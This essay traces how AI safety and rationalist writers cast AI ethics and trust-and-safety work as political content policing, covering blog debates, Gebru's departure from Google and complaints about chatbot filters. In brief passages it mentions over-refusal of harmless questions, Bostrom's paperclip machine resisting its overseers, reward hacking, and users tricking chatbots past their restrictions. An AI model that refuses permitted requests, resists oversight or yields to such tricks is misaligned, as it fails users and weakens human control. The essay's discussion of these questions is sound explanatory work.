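# How AI safety advocates portrayed AI ethics as political content policing

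## AI safety, AI ethics, and trust and safety

AI safety, in the older sense, is research meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. AI ethics is research on bias, fairness, privacy, labour and accountability in AI systems, many of them already in use. Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for teams that deal with fraud, abuse and prohibited content on online services. From about 2020, many writers concerned with AI safety described AI ethics and trust and safety as political content policing. They complained that companies had begun to use the word "safety" for keeping chatbots inoffensive, and that the people doing this work were mostly fighting a culture war. Ethics researchers disputed this description and made their own criticisms of AI safety. Investors and politicians later joined the dispute.

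Everyone involved in the original quarrel thought AI systems could do harm. But they had come to that view in different ways, and they mostly published in different places and worked for different employers.

### Researchers worried about catastrophe

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that more capable machines would bring the "dominance of the machine" nearer. A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) regards most thought on the subject before 2000 as speculation and says more formal work began in the 2000s, mainly with two people.

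Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, in 2000. The institute first aimed to build a benevolent superintelligence itself, and later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote the book *Superintelligence*. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. It also resists its overseers, because their interference would mean fewer paperclips. The machine does this without malice, because it has a badly chosen goal and great ability. The work of giving AI systems the goals their makers or users intend came to be known as alignment.

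In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller credit the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning these philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. The problems it covered included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check.

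Much of this research happens outside universities. AI companies and non-profit groups do a growing share of it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and researchers often publish on web forums or preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone when they collected the field's papers, and had to gather much of the material from laboratories' and individual authors' websites. Researchers publish this way partly because those who expect human-level AI within a few years do not like to wait months for a conference.

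Money is another part of the explanation. Many of AI safety's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as a community with shared moral convictions and its own ways of producing knowledge, held together by forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

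That description fits the field's core better than the wider group now involved. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics long thought the field "very fringe". But in May 2023 hundreds of experts, including the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

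People in the field call their work "AI safety" or "alignment", and sometimes "existential safety" when they want to be exact. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The simplest definition of AI safety covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include much of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

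### The rationalist community

Many of the writers who made the complaint about content policing belonged to, or wrote for, the rationalist community. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* page defines this as a social and intellectual community interested in cognitive bias, probability and existential risk, centred on the website LessWrong. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, it grew out of the comments on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that now belongs to the economist Robin Hanson. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism and AI safety, but many safety researchers are not rationalists, and rationalists write about many subjects besides AI.

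Yudkowsky, the community's founding figure, started LessWrong in 2009. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. Scott Alexander is the pen name of a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist whose blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, brought rationalist arguments to a much wider audience. Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long review of OpenAI's rules for its models, he called their emphasis on users' intellectual freedom "pretty great".

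### Researchers on bias and accountability

AI ethics is organized more like a conventional academic field. Its two main conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and the other on AI, ethics and society (AIES), both date from 2018, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could treat their proceedings as a fair sample of the field. Researchers sometimes call the work itself FAccT, or FATE, which adds "ethics" to the list. Other people in the field work on company ethics teams or at research and advocacy groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the field's intellectual roots to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology.

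Ethics researchers typically study cases like a program that screens job applicants or sets credit scores and treats some groups worse than others. The program may be doing exactly what its designers asked. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often diagnose a failure as a wrongly specified goal, whereas ethics researchers look for social systems that encode and enlarge old inequities. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose values the goal represented, and tend to recommend regulation, outside scrutiny or a say for the people affected, along with changes to the software.

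*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), by the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, presents the AI ethics side. It contrasts an "existential risk" camp with advocates who focus on AI's current effects on workers, the climate and civil rights. Two sharp critics of the existential risk camp, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, group rationalism and effective altruism with several other philosophies under the acronym TESCREAL.

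The labels cause offence. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased system used by police is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges. Calling only the other field "ethics" is also odd, since the claim that we have a duty to protect future generations is an ethical one.

Roytburg and Miller looked at 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same category, AI safety or AI ethics. The figure deserves some caution because they sorted papers by keywords and left out preprints, where much safety research appears. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Still, a researcher in either field could easily know the other mainly through essays and social media posts.

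### Teams that police abuse

The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online shopping. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, found an early use in a 1999 press release from the auction site eBay. It announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" that offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 eBay hired a former federal prosecutor to run a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that would catch fraud before any money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust between users and in the company, and "safety" meant the safety of users. The industry was using the word "safety" in 1999, a year before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

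Trust and safety teams first dealt with fraud and spam. As social media filled the internet with user-made material, their work grew to cover child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, terrorism, hate speech, harassment and misinformation. Much of this abuse involves using a product as its designers intended, such as sending a threat through a messaging app. According to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work by the mid-2010s. The field now has its own journal, conferences and a professional association with more than 2,000 members, but the paper also describes recent dismissals and a shift towards paperwork for legal compliance.

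Trust and safety teams work for companies, and their profession is open about the commercial motive. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists among the reasons for the field's growth the discovery that unchecked abuse erodes company reputations and profits. Protecting a company from offensive or embarrassing output is called brand safety. But TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* also includes defending users' freedom of expression among the things a team may do, and a rule against fraud or child abuse would be worth having regardless of its effect on the brand.

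### How a company shapes what a model writes

Chatbots changed the problem for companies, because the offensive or dangerous text now came from their own product. Companies have several tools for dealing with such text, but each can wrongly block a harmless question. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example of such a question in its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models' behaviour: "What is the volume of a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter?" The answer, from the formula (4/3)πr³, is about 4.2 cubic metres. OpenAI wants its models to give it and classes a refusal as a violation, on the ground that merely mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. If a chatbot refuses anyway, the fault could lie in any of several places.

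A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, so it can produce slurs or instructions for making explosives as readily as harmless text. The company then trains it further on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. If the raters saw many malicious questions about bombs and few innocent ones, the chatbot may have learned a cruder rule than anyone intended, which is to refuse any question containing the word "bomb". OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says that training can instil behaviour that conflicts with the company's rules, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

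The written policy sets the target for that training. OpenAI sorts instructions into five levels of authority. The highest level is "root" rules, which nobody in a conversation can override. "System" rules, which only OpenAI can change, come second. Instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model) come third, and instructions from users come fourth. The lowest level is guidelines, which context can override.

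Under this policy, a few words determine whether the model may answer the bomb question. If the user says he wants to build the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosive, a root rule applies and the model must refuse to do the same calculation. The model may not ask about his intent either, because OpenAI counts that question as a violation too. A model that reads intent into the bare question will therefore refuse it, even though the policy is clear.

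Hidden instructions can produce the same result. The company or the developer can place text, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and the user normally never sees it. For example, the developer of a homework app might instruct the chatbot not to discuss weapons with children. If the chatbot then declines the bomb question, this time it has followed the rules, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's, but to the child it looks like the same failure.

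The last layer is filters, separate programs called classifiers that check what goes into the model and what comes out. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. When one detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Staff may also warn or ban an account. A filter for explosives could easily flag a sentence that mentions both a bomb and a measurement.

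Companies know about false alarms of this kind. For Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration listed signs that distinguish worrying talk of nuclear weapons from ordinary talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

A company can use the same ratings, policy, hidden instructions and filters to stop a chatbot from insulting someone as it uses to stop it from helping with weapons. OpenAI puts its ban on detailed help with weapons and its ban on slurs and other hateful content about protected groups at the same root level, which no user or developer can override. Its rules on ordinary rudeness are at a lower level, so the model should make fun of a short, balding professor if he asks it to. It should include "no parents" in a flatmate advertisement but leave out "no white people".

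The staff overlap as well. One department at Anthropic, Safeguards, covers spam, self-harm, election information, political bias and weapons. Its recruitment notice, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, describes a team focused on "present day and near future harms" that also builds the filters meant to stop Claude from giving dangerous help. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm as one aim of its policy and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as the next. A user whose question is refused cannot tell from the apology which of those aims the refusal was meant to serve.

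## Rationalist writers on social-justice politics, 2007 to 2021

Several of the rationalist writers who objected to chatbot refusals had already spent years arguing about social-justice politics, which centres on the disadvantages people face because of their race, sex or other group membership. Opponents often call it "woke". These writers argued mostly on blogs, and at first the arguments had little to do with AI. But they gave readers ready-made ideas about how activists use words and what happens to people who contradict activists.

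### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The community's early advice was to be wary of politics altogether. In February 2007 Yudkowsky published *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, in which he blamed evolution for the low quality of political argument. He wrote that being on the wrong side of a political dispute could get our distant ancestors killed, so people now argue about the minimum wage with instincts that evolved for a fight. Once they pick a side, they treat arguments as "soldiers", supporting every argument for it and attacking every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like helping the enemy. According to a summary LessWrong later ran with the post, anyone who had to use political examples to teach rationality should take them from the distant past.

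Some LessWrong readers thought that people who planned to build a superintelligence could not possibly follow this advice. Every serving politician would lose income and status to such a machine. Any plan to give it humanity's values would also need a way to weigh different people's values against each other, which is more or less a voting system. The objection seems right, and it leads directly to the ethics researchers' question of whose values a system serves.

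### "Social Justice and Words, Words, Words"

Alexander wrote about politics at length on Slate Star Codex. In his July 2014 post "Social Justice and Words, Words, Words", he borrowed the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's motte-and-bailey analogy. In a motte-and-bailey castle, the lord lived off pleasant, productive land (the bailey) and retreated to an ugly stone tower on a mound (the motte) only when somebody attacked.

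Alexander thought activists did the same with claims. *Motte And Bailey*, by the blogger Malcolm Pollack (2014), reprints extracts in which one bailey is the claim that men should not take part in discussions about gender. When somebody challenges it, the activist retreats to the motte, the claim that men should not barge into spaces meant for women. Few people would argue with that, so the challenger gives up and the activist goes back to the first claim.

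The post also discussed the words "racism" and "privilege", which activists described as plain names for things that many people do and should stop doing. Alexander thought they were weapons that could mark a person as having no right to an opinion. As a test, he suggested that people would accept the words calmly and not much mind whom they described if they were only descriptions, but would fight over the definitions and try to apply them to somebody else if they were weapons. He thought people did the latter. This test is weaker than it looks. Someone rightly accused of fraud will also quarrel with the definition of fraud and point at other people, so a fight over a word shows that the accusation is damaging but is little evidence of whether it is true.

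Other readers objected to the motte-and-bailey metaphor itself, because often one person defends the modest claim and a different person makes the bold one, so nobody has retreated. Shackel answered this on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He agreed that two people cannot jointly commit a fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument. But a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, he argued, and a person who declares allegiance to it can fairly be criticised for how it works. This answer works well for a school of philosophy with its own texts, but less well for a political movement with no membership list, because a critic can pair any moderate with any extremist.

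People on the left were making similar complaints. *Social Justice and Language* (2014), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, gathered several articles about outrage and weaponised language among activists. In one, Jack Halberstam, the director of a centre for feminist research, complained that groups with a common cause were punishing each other instead of going after bankers and politicians.

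Alexander restated Shackel's idea in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* because he thought he had explained it badly the first time. He considered popularising it one of the better things he had done with the blog. The idea carries over easily to the word "safety". A company can defend its filters by talking about bombs, then use the filters mainly to avoid embarrassment. A writer who had spent years looking for mottes and baileys would be quick to suspect this, sometimes correctly.

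### "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup"

Later in 2014 Alexander published *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup*, which LessWrong reposted in 2017. He asked why so many educated liberals praised every group except their own. He began his answer by observing that people rarely hate the group most different from themselves, but instead hate one that lives nearby and differs a little. For example, the Nazis got on reasonably well with the Japanese but murdered German Jews, who spoke their language and looked like them.

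Alexander argued that the neighbours American liberals hate are conservatives. He called liberals the Blue Tribe and conservatives the Red Tribe, and described them by their tastes as much as their votes, associating the first with arugula and Priuses and the second with guns and American football. He thought that when a white liberal denounces "white people" or "America", the real target is the Red Tribe, so what looks like humble self-criticism is an attack on somebody else.

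Alexander supported this with an experiment by the political scientists Iyengar and Westwood, who asked people to award a scholarship based on candidates' résumés. Some résumés showed the candidate's race and others mentioned a party's youth organisation. Democrats favoured their own party's candidate by about 80 to 20 and Republicans by 69 to 31. White participants split only 56 to 44 by race, in the opposite direction from what was expected. Alexander concluded that partisan hostility is stronger than racial hostility, but insisted that racism does more harm because it falls on a small group with fewer resources.

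Part of the difference may exist because people have good reason to hide a racial preference from a researcher and little reason to hide a partisan one. The gap was narrower in a reaction-time test, which is harder to fake, with a bias of 0.95 standard deviations for party and 0.61 for race.

Alexander's own criticism of the essay was harsher. In its last part he called it bad and said he had made exactly the mistake he was warning about. He reasoned that because he had enjoyed writing it, and nobody enjoys attacking their own side, the Blue Tribe had to be his outgroup and he must belong to a third group, the libertarian-leaning, technical Grey Tribe. He also predicted that people would use the essay to attack liberals. The American Conservative later quoted it at length, including the passage about liberals who spend their lives insulting the other tribe.

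Alexander did not discuss how his theory applies to AI research. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics study the same systems, sometimes at the same companies, and have slightly different worries about them. His theory implies that they are more likely to hate each other than to hate people who have never thought about AI.

### What members said about their own politics

Surveys found almost no conservatives among the readers, though these essays might suggest otherwise. In the same essay, Alexander reported the results of the previous year's LessWrong survey. Among Americans who identified with one of the two main parties, 80% were Democrats and 20% Republicans. Nearly all of those Republicans were libertarians who thought the party the lesser evil. When the survey offered "libertarian" as a choice, only 4% of respondents identified as conservative. That 4% consisted of 3% who were neoreactionaries,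 a sect that wanted a king, and about 1% who were ordinary American conservatives.

In early results from a LessWrong survey, members were on average favourable to both feminism and social justice. On a five-point scale, men rated feminism 3.75 on average and women rated it 4.40, while social justice averaged 3.55 among men and 4.21 among women. People who wrote the site's main posts were slightly less favourable to feminism than the average reader.

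So a typical member seems to have liked the cause but disliked some of its campaigners, a common position among liberals. These figures describe readers, though, and don't measure which opinions got the most attention. A tiny faction can also be conspicuous. Pollack, for instance, had found Alexander's essay on words through Nick Land, a leading neoreactionary writer.

Voting for Democrats also does not mean that someone understands activists. One LessWrong member from outside the site's usual demographic thought most readers lived in a similar bubble of ideas and were "allergic to history" when they discussed social justice.

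### "Untitled" and the problem of the sample

In December 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, described his youth in a discussion of sexual harassment on his blog. From the age of 12 until his mid-twenties he had been terrified that a woman would find out he desired her, and at one point he begged a psychiatrist for drugs that would chemically castrate him. He partly blamed university workshops that listed endless kinds of behaviour that might be harassment but never any that definitely was not. He said he was still 97% on board with feminism but could not recognise his experience in the phrase "male privilege".

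The feminist blogger Amanda Marcotte called this entitled whining. The journalist Laurie Penny was much gentler in *On Nerd Entitlement* (2014). Penny accepted that Aaronson's suffering was real, but argued that a traumatic upbringing is different from structural oppression, which is a disadvantage built into how a society works.

Alexander replied to both in "Untitled". In his main argument, quoted by Econlib (2015), he said that he stopped shaming women for having sex when feminists told him it made their lives worse. But when men said that shaming nerds made their lives worse, he argued, feminists wrote articles about nerds' sense of entitlement. He thought it irrelevant whether Penny or Aaronson had suffered more, since people who learn that they are making someone miserable should stop.

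This rule of conduct is hard to fault, but it does not really answer Penny, who was not defending the insults and had said that shame had no place in feminism. Alexander replied, based on what he had seen online, that feminists shamed nerds constantly. He wrote that insults like "neckbeard" came "always, always, ALWAYS" from a self-described feminist.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2015), who admired Alexander, found this hard to believe. Alexander had told him that he used several programs to filter social media and had blocked the friends who shared the worst material, but still could not avoid it. Caplan had been a nerd for decades and estimated that 95% of his friends were male nerds, many of them young and single, yet he had encountered the problem almost nowhere except in Alexander's posts.

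The left-wing magazine Current Affairs, in *In Defense Of Social Justice* (2018), complained that critics of social-justice politics made too little effort to understand it. Alexander's reply to the magazine that year, *Response To Response To Against Response To Whatever*, addressed the charge that he let random Twitter users stand for the whole social-justice left. The charge is a reasonable criticism of "Untitled" in particular, because Alexander had good evidence that some feminists were cruel to some nerds but no real evidence of how many.

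He partly conceded the point. *Scott Untitled*, an anonymous comparison of two versions of the essay, shows that he later toned it down. He changed a claim that readers of feminist articles "will" meet a stock story about a disgusting nerd to say that they "may well" meet one. He also cut a charge that Penny had minimised Aaronson's suffering "in every way possible", and added a note calling the essay his most controversial post in ten years of blogging and asking people not to judge the blog by it. Aaronson himself had been happier with Penny than his defender was, and in *What I believe* he singled out Penny's response as one for others to study if they wanted to change minds.

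### "Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning"

Three years later, Scott Aaronson and Scott Alexander discussed what a scientist should do about a belief that is dangerous to question. Aaronson's *The Kolmogorov option* cited as an example Andrey Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician who avoided political trouble, trained a generation of mathematicians and founded schools for gifted children. Alexander replied with *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017), which argued that even a false orthodoxy that is harmless in itself does great damage.

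Alexander imagined a government that orders everyone to believe that thunder comes before lightning, a belief with no practical consequences. The government cannot admit that the belief is false and ask people to pretend, so it has to insist that the belief is true. Naive and curious people try to correct the mistake. His real example was Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician who wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was running the economy wrongly, and somehow survived.

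Alexander argued that the better a school is at teaching people to question things, the more heretics it produces, and the more likely the authorities are to close it. He also argued that careerists who will lie in public get the senior jobs, and that fields full of clever people get a reputation for being unsound. He still wanted people like Kolmogorov to form a "whisper network" that would warn the naive which subjects were dangerous and reassure them that they were not mad, rather than telling everyone to speak out.

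The essay never mentions social justice. Readers who took it as a comment on American universities or technology companies inferred this, though the inference was plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz later drew on the essay when he wrote about Google's Gemini.

The first commenter, hnau, called lightning a bad example because the belief is obviously false and useless to the society that enforces it. Medieval theology and Soviet communism were neither so obviously false nor so useless, and a person who attacks such a belief in the name of truth may be taking sides in a power struggle without noticing. The parable is also hard to apply to rules about speech. A rule that made a chatbot give false answers could do the damage Alexander described, but a ban on slurs could not, because it does not require anyone to believe anything.

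A later LessWrong post, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, used coin flips to show how silence can mislead people. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 flips will produce about 100 tails. A reporter who mentions only those tails can convince a trusting listener that the coin favours tails, without lying. In another example from the post, the same reported flips justify a probability of 0.89 or 0.06, depending on how the listener assumes the reporter chose them. The public will draw the wrong conclusion from what members of a whisper network publish because, unlike the members, it doesn't know what they leave out.

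### The *New York Times* and Slate Star Codex

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, told Aaronson that he was writing about Alexander, his blog and the rationalists. The newspaper intended to print Alexander's real surname. Alexander objected that this would harm his work as a psychiatrist and put him at risk, deleted the blog, and asked readers to complain politely to the newspaper. Lewis-Kraus (2020), who reported on the dispute, thought that asking for politeness gave Alexander plausible deniability for a request he surely knew readers would take as incitement.

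Alexander returned in January 2021 with Astral Codex Ten and published his name, Scott Siskind, himself. The *Times* article, published on 13 February, presented Slate Star Codex as a window into the thinking of Silicon Valley, including the people building AI, and as a place to discuss ideas unwelcome elsewhere. It also said that Alexander had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and IQ. Alexander replied that the post was about poverty, and that the article had used it to imply that he shared Murray's views on race.

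Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, took the article's central claim to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He called this entirely correct, in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. That is a fair defence of open discussion, but it does not settle the factual dispute, because critics were asking which bad ideas this community in particular had encouraged.

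In *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (2021), another MetaFilter thread, one popular comment described a blog where people with "Engineer's Disease", the belief that technical skill makes you an expert on everything, reached "rational" conclusions that were often socially conservative. Another commenter thought Alexander was one of the few writers influential in Silicon Valley who was not glib about free speech. This commenter quoted a 2014 post in which Alexander compared the spread of harmful ideas online to bioweapon labs emptying germs into the water supply, which shows that he did not simply oppose moderation.

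### Timnit Gebru leaves Google

Between the deletion of the blog and the *Times* article, AI ethics researchers also had a public dispute with a powerful institution, Google. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

The dispute was over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models that Gebru co-wrote. It argued that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from quantities of text too large for anyone to check, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. The company ended her employment immediately. Jeff Dean, the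 head of Google's AI division, said the paper had ignored relevant research. More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Very little of this resembles content policing. The paper's advice to choose and document training text more carefully comes closest, since those choices do affect what a model will write. Gebru's supporters saw a company suppressing research that threatened its products, and in their account she looks rather like one of the heretics in Alexander's parable.

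Yudkowsky tweeted about AI ethics on 28 December, less than four weeks after Gebru left Google. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the tweet's opening words, which ask whether somebody in "AI ethics" is "Terribly Concerned" about something. The quotation marks and capitals are mockery, and Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly sides with AI safety, counts the tweet as a snide remark. The quoted words do not mention Gebru or Google. The date makes a connection plausible, but it is an inference, as is any link to the older quarrel over social justice. One man's joke is also weak evidence of what other rationalists thought about her departure. Häggström found such remarks from the safety side only occasionally, and says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the work ethics researchers actually do.

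## The complaint in 2022 that content filters were being called safety

In 2022 OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E to the public and released ChatGPT, and many people encountered an AI company's content filters for the first time. Both products refused some requests that seemed harmless. Companies called such limits safety measures, and writers who used "safety" to mean preventing human extinction began to object.

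### The "safety theater" post

One long objection, "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage", appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Its author, who had some background in public relations, described a typical product launch. A company promises artists unprecedented freedom. A user types something innocuous and gets a warning that they may lose their account if they make more requests like it. The next request produces a gory picture or an offensive stereotype anyway. The author suspected that the filter was mainly meant to protect the company from liability, and compared it to "hygiene theater", the pandemic precautions that made people trust public health institutions less.

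The author reasoned that somebody would copy any published model within months and leave out the filter, so the filter only protected the original company from blame. The author also argued that if an output were really dangerous, the company should not release the model at all. This overlooks the many outputs that do moderate harm. A filter that stops a bored teenager from faking a photograph of a classmate is worth something even if a determined person can find another tool.

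The main example was OpenAI, which many people regarded as the leading "AI safety" company. The author complained that its best-known safety measures were the staged release of the text model GPT-2 and a ban on using DALL-E to generate or edit photorealistic faces. The author took no position on whether these were good rules and objected only to marketing them as "AI safety" and "minimizing risk". One LessWrong commenter answered that a faked photograph can hurt someone other than the user or the company. That seems right, and it makes the ban a poor example of a company presenting protection from liability as concern for others. The ban is an ordinary rule from the trust and safety industry, which had been using the word "safety" since the 1990s.

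The post's most general argument was that censorship has a bad record. It cited the Hays Code, Hollywood's old rules on film content, and a Chinese image generator that rejected any prompt containing the word "democracy". An EA Forum commenter found this too generic because it didn't explain what was wrong with stopping a model from writing slurs or threats. People had recently tricked a Twitter bot built on GPT-3 into threatening violence. The author replied that automated filters can't measure violence or prejudice and have to use crude proxies. TikTok's filters, for example, had led users to invent substitute words, which made videos about sex education and war harder to find. The commenter accepted this for filters on people but thought that wrongly blocking a language model does much less damage than wrongly silencing a person. The author conceded that the argument was not particularly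 strong.

Alexander offers a better test in *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*. He defines moderation as the normal business practice of making sure customers like a product, and censorship as making sure that people in power approve of what is on a platform, whatever the customers want. This kind of censorship needs a third party who blocks a message between a willing sender and a willing receiver. A chatbot fits that definition badly because the company is more or less the sender. When the company's chatbot declines to write a rude poem, the company resembles a shop that won't stock a magazine. To call the refusal censorship, one would have to show that somebody else forced the company to refuse. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the press had applied such force. Trolls had coaxed racist tweets out of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, newspapers had criticised biased models, and companies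 had become terrified of publishing anything that might say something off-colour. Bad publicity does put pressure on companies, but far less than a ban would.

The author also argued that filters hide misalignment, because a model that can produce a harmful result is not aligned, even if a filter catches the result before the user sees it. Serious faults might go unnoticed because nobody outside the company could look at them. Commenters doubted that anyone was fooled, since researchers worried about extinction already assumed that filtering outputs would not stop a dangerous AI, and most of the public seemed to see the filters as a patch. A company can also test the unfiltered model in private. The argument is stronger against a company that points to its filter as proof that the model is safe.

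The post's remaining argument was that calling content rules "AI safety" would make people dismiss the whole field, including the work on extinction. As evidence, the author showed a few tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". This annoyed several LessWrong readers. One called the tweets random potshots. Another noted that none had as many as 1,000 likes and said that for every tweet supporting the author it was easy to find two on the other side. Another reader defended the tweets as something like a barometer, useful for predicting trouble even if they weren't interesting in themselves. The critics had the stronger case, because a handful of tweets can show that some people confused the two kinds of work, but not how many did or whether those people would ever have supported research on extinction.

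The post itself was not very political, but an EA Forum commenter wrote that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians distrusted "Big Tech censorship" and saw "lefty, coddling" values spreading into AI research. The commenter wanted people working on extinction risk to keep their distance from "partisan" work on offensive content. The author disagreed that this was a left-right issue, saying that people on the left were just as frustrated when filters blocked sex education or queer topics. The commenter then admitted to dramatising one side.

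The author's proposals were mostly modest. Companies should block as little as they could, use separate names for separate kinds of safety work, and admit it when a rule exists to avoid lawsuits. The author thought users would resent "we'll get sued" much less than "we know what's best for you". A more awkward proposal was to prefer methods users would not notice, such as removing sexual images from the training data instead of blocking sexual requests. One LessWrong commenter called this unethical because it amounted to advice on how to censor people without their noticing. He wanted filters to be blatant, so that users could trust that the company was not deceiving them.

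### Aaronson on two communities that "despise each other"

Scott Aaronson was five months into a year's leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI when he spoke to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas at Austin. Häggström (2022) dated the talk to 14 November and recommended it as better than any overview he had managed himself. The cryptocurrency company FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had collapsed just before the talk.

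In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson told the students that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" sound like synonyms to an outsider but belong to two communities that "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the near-identical factions in a Monty Python film. The joke makes roughly the same point as Alexander's essay on outgroups.

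He warned that he was oversimplifying radically. He said ethics people worry that current systems will be racist or will make greedy companies richer, while alignment people worry that a superintelligent system will kill everyone. He mentioned OpenAI's filters while describing the ethics side. GPT's filters were meant to prevent hate speech, bad medical advice and the advocacy of violence, and DALL-E's blocked pornography, violent scenes and images of the Prophet Muhammad. So he also classed content filters as "ethics", though he worked on safety at OpenAI. But bad medical advice is an odd item for a list of culture-war concerns, because few people of any politics want a chatbot to give it.

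Aaronson thought politics made the hostility worse, because ethics people were almost all on the left and alignment people were often "centrists or libertarians or whatever". That is plausible, but the LessWrong surveys had found very few conservatives, so most of this quarrel was between people who would have voted for the same party.

He joined neither side. He said he followed a "reform" version of alignment and wanted one scientific field that could cover every worry about AI, from biased systems in use today to the most speculative future risks.

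Häggström examined the quip in his 2024 essay and found that calls for the other side to give up attention came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, particularly after two open letters about extreme risks in the spring of 2023. He had expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing attention. He also cited two preliminary studies suggesting that the competition may not exist. Measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose during the rest of 2023, and in an experiment people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Many other things happened in 2023, so the first result proves little about cause. Häggström's comparison also misses part of the complaint. The "safety theater" post asked companies to stop using a word, not ethics researchers to stop working or talking, so a count of demands for silence would leave it out.

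### Alexander on ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out two weeks after Aaronson's talk. In December, Alexander wrote about it on Astral Codex Ten and described a pattern that every corporate chatbot followed. The company trains the bot never to say anything offensive, journalists trick it into saying that it loves racism, and the company withdraws it or promises to do better. OpenAI had tried hard to prevent this, mainly by training on human ratings, but users still got past the restrictions, often by disguising their requests.

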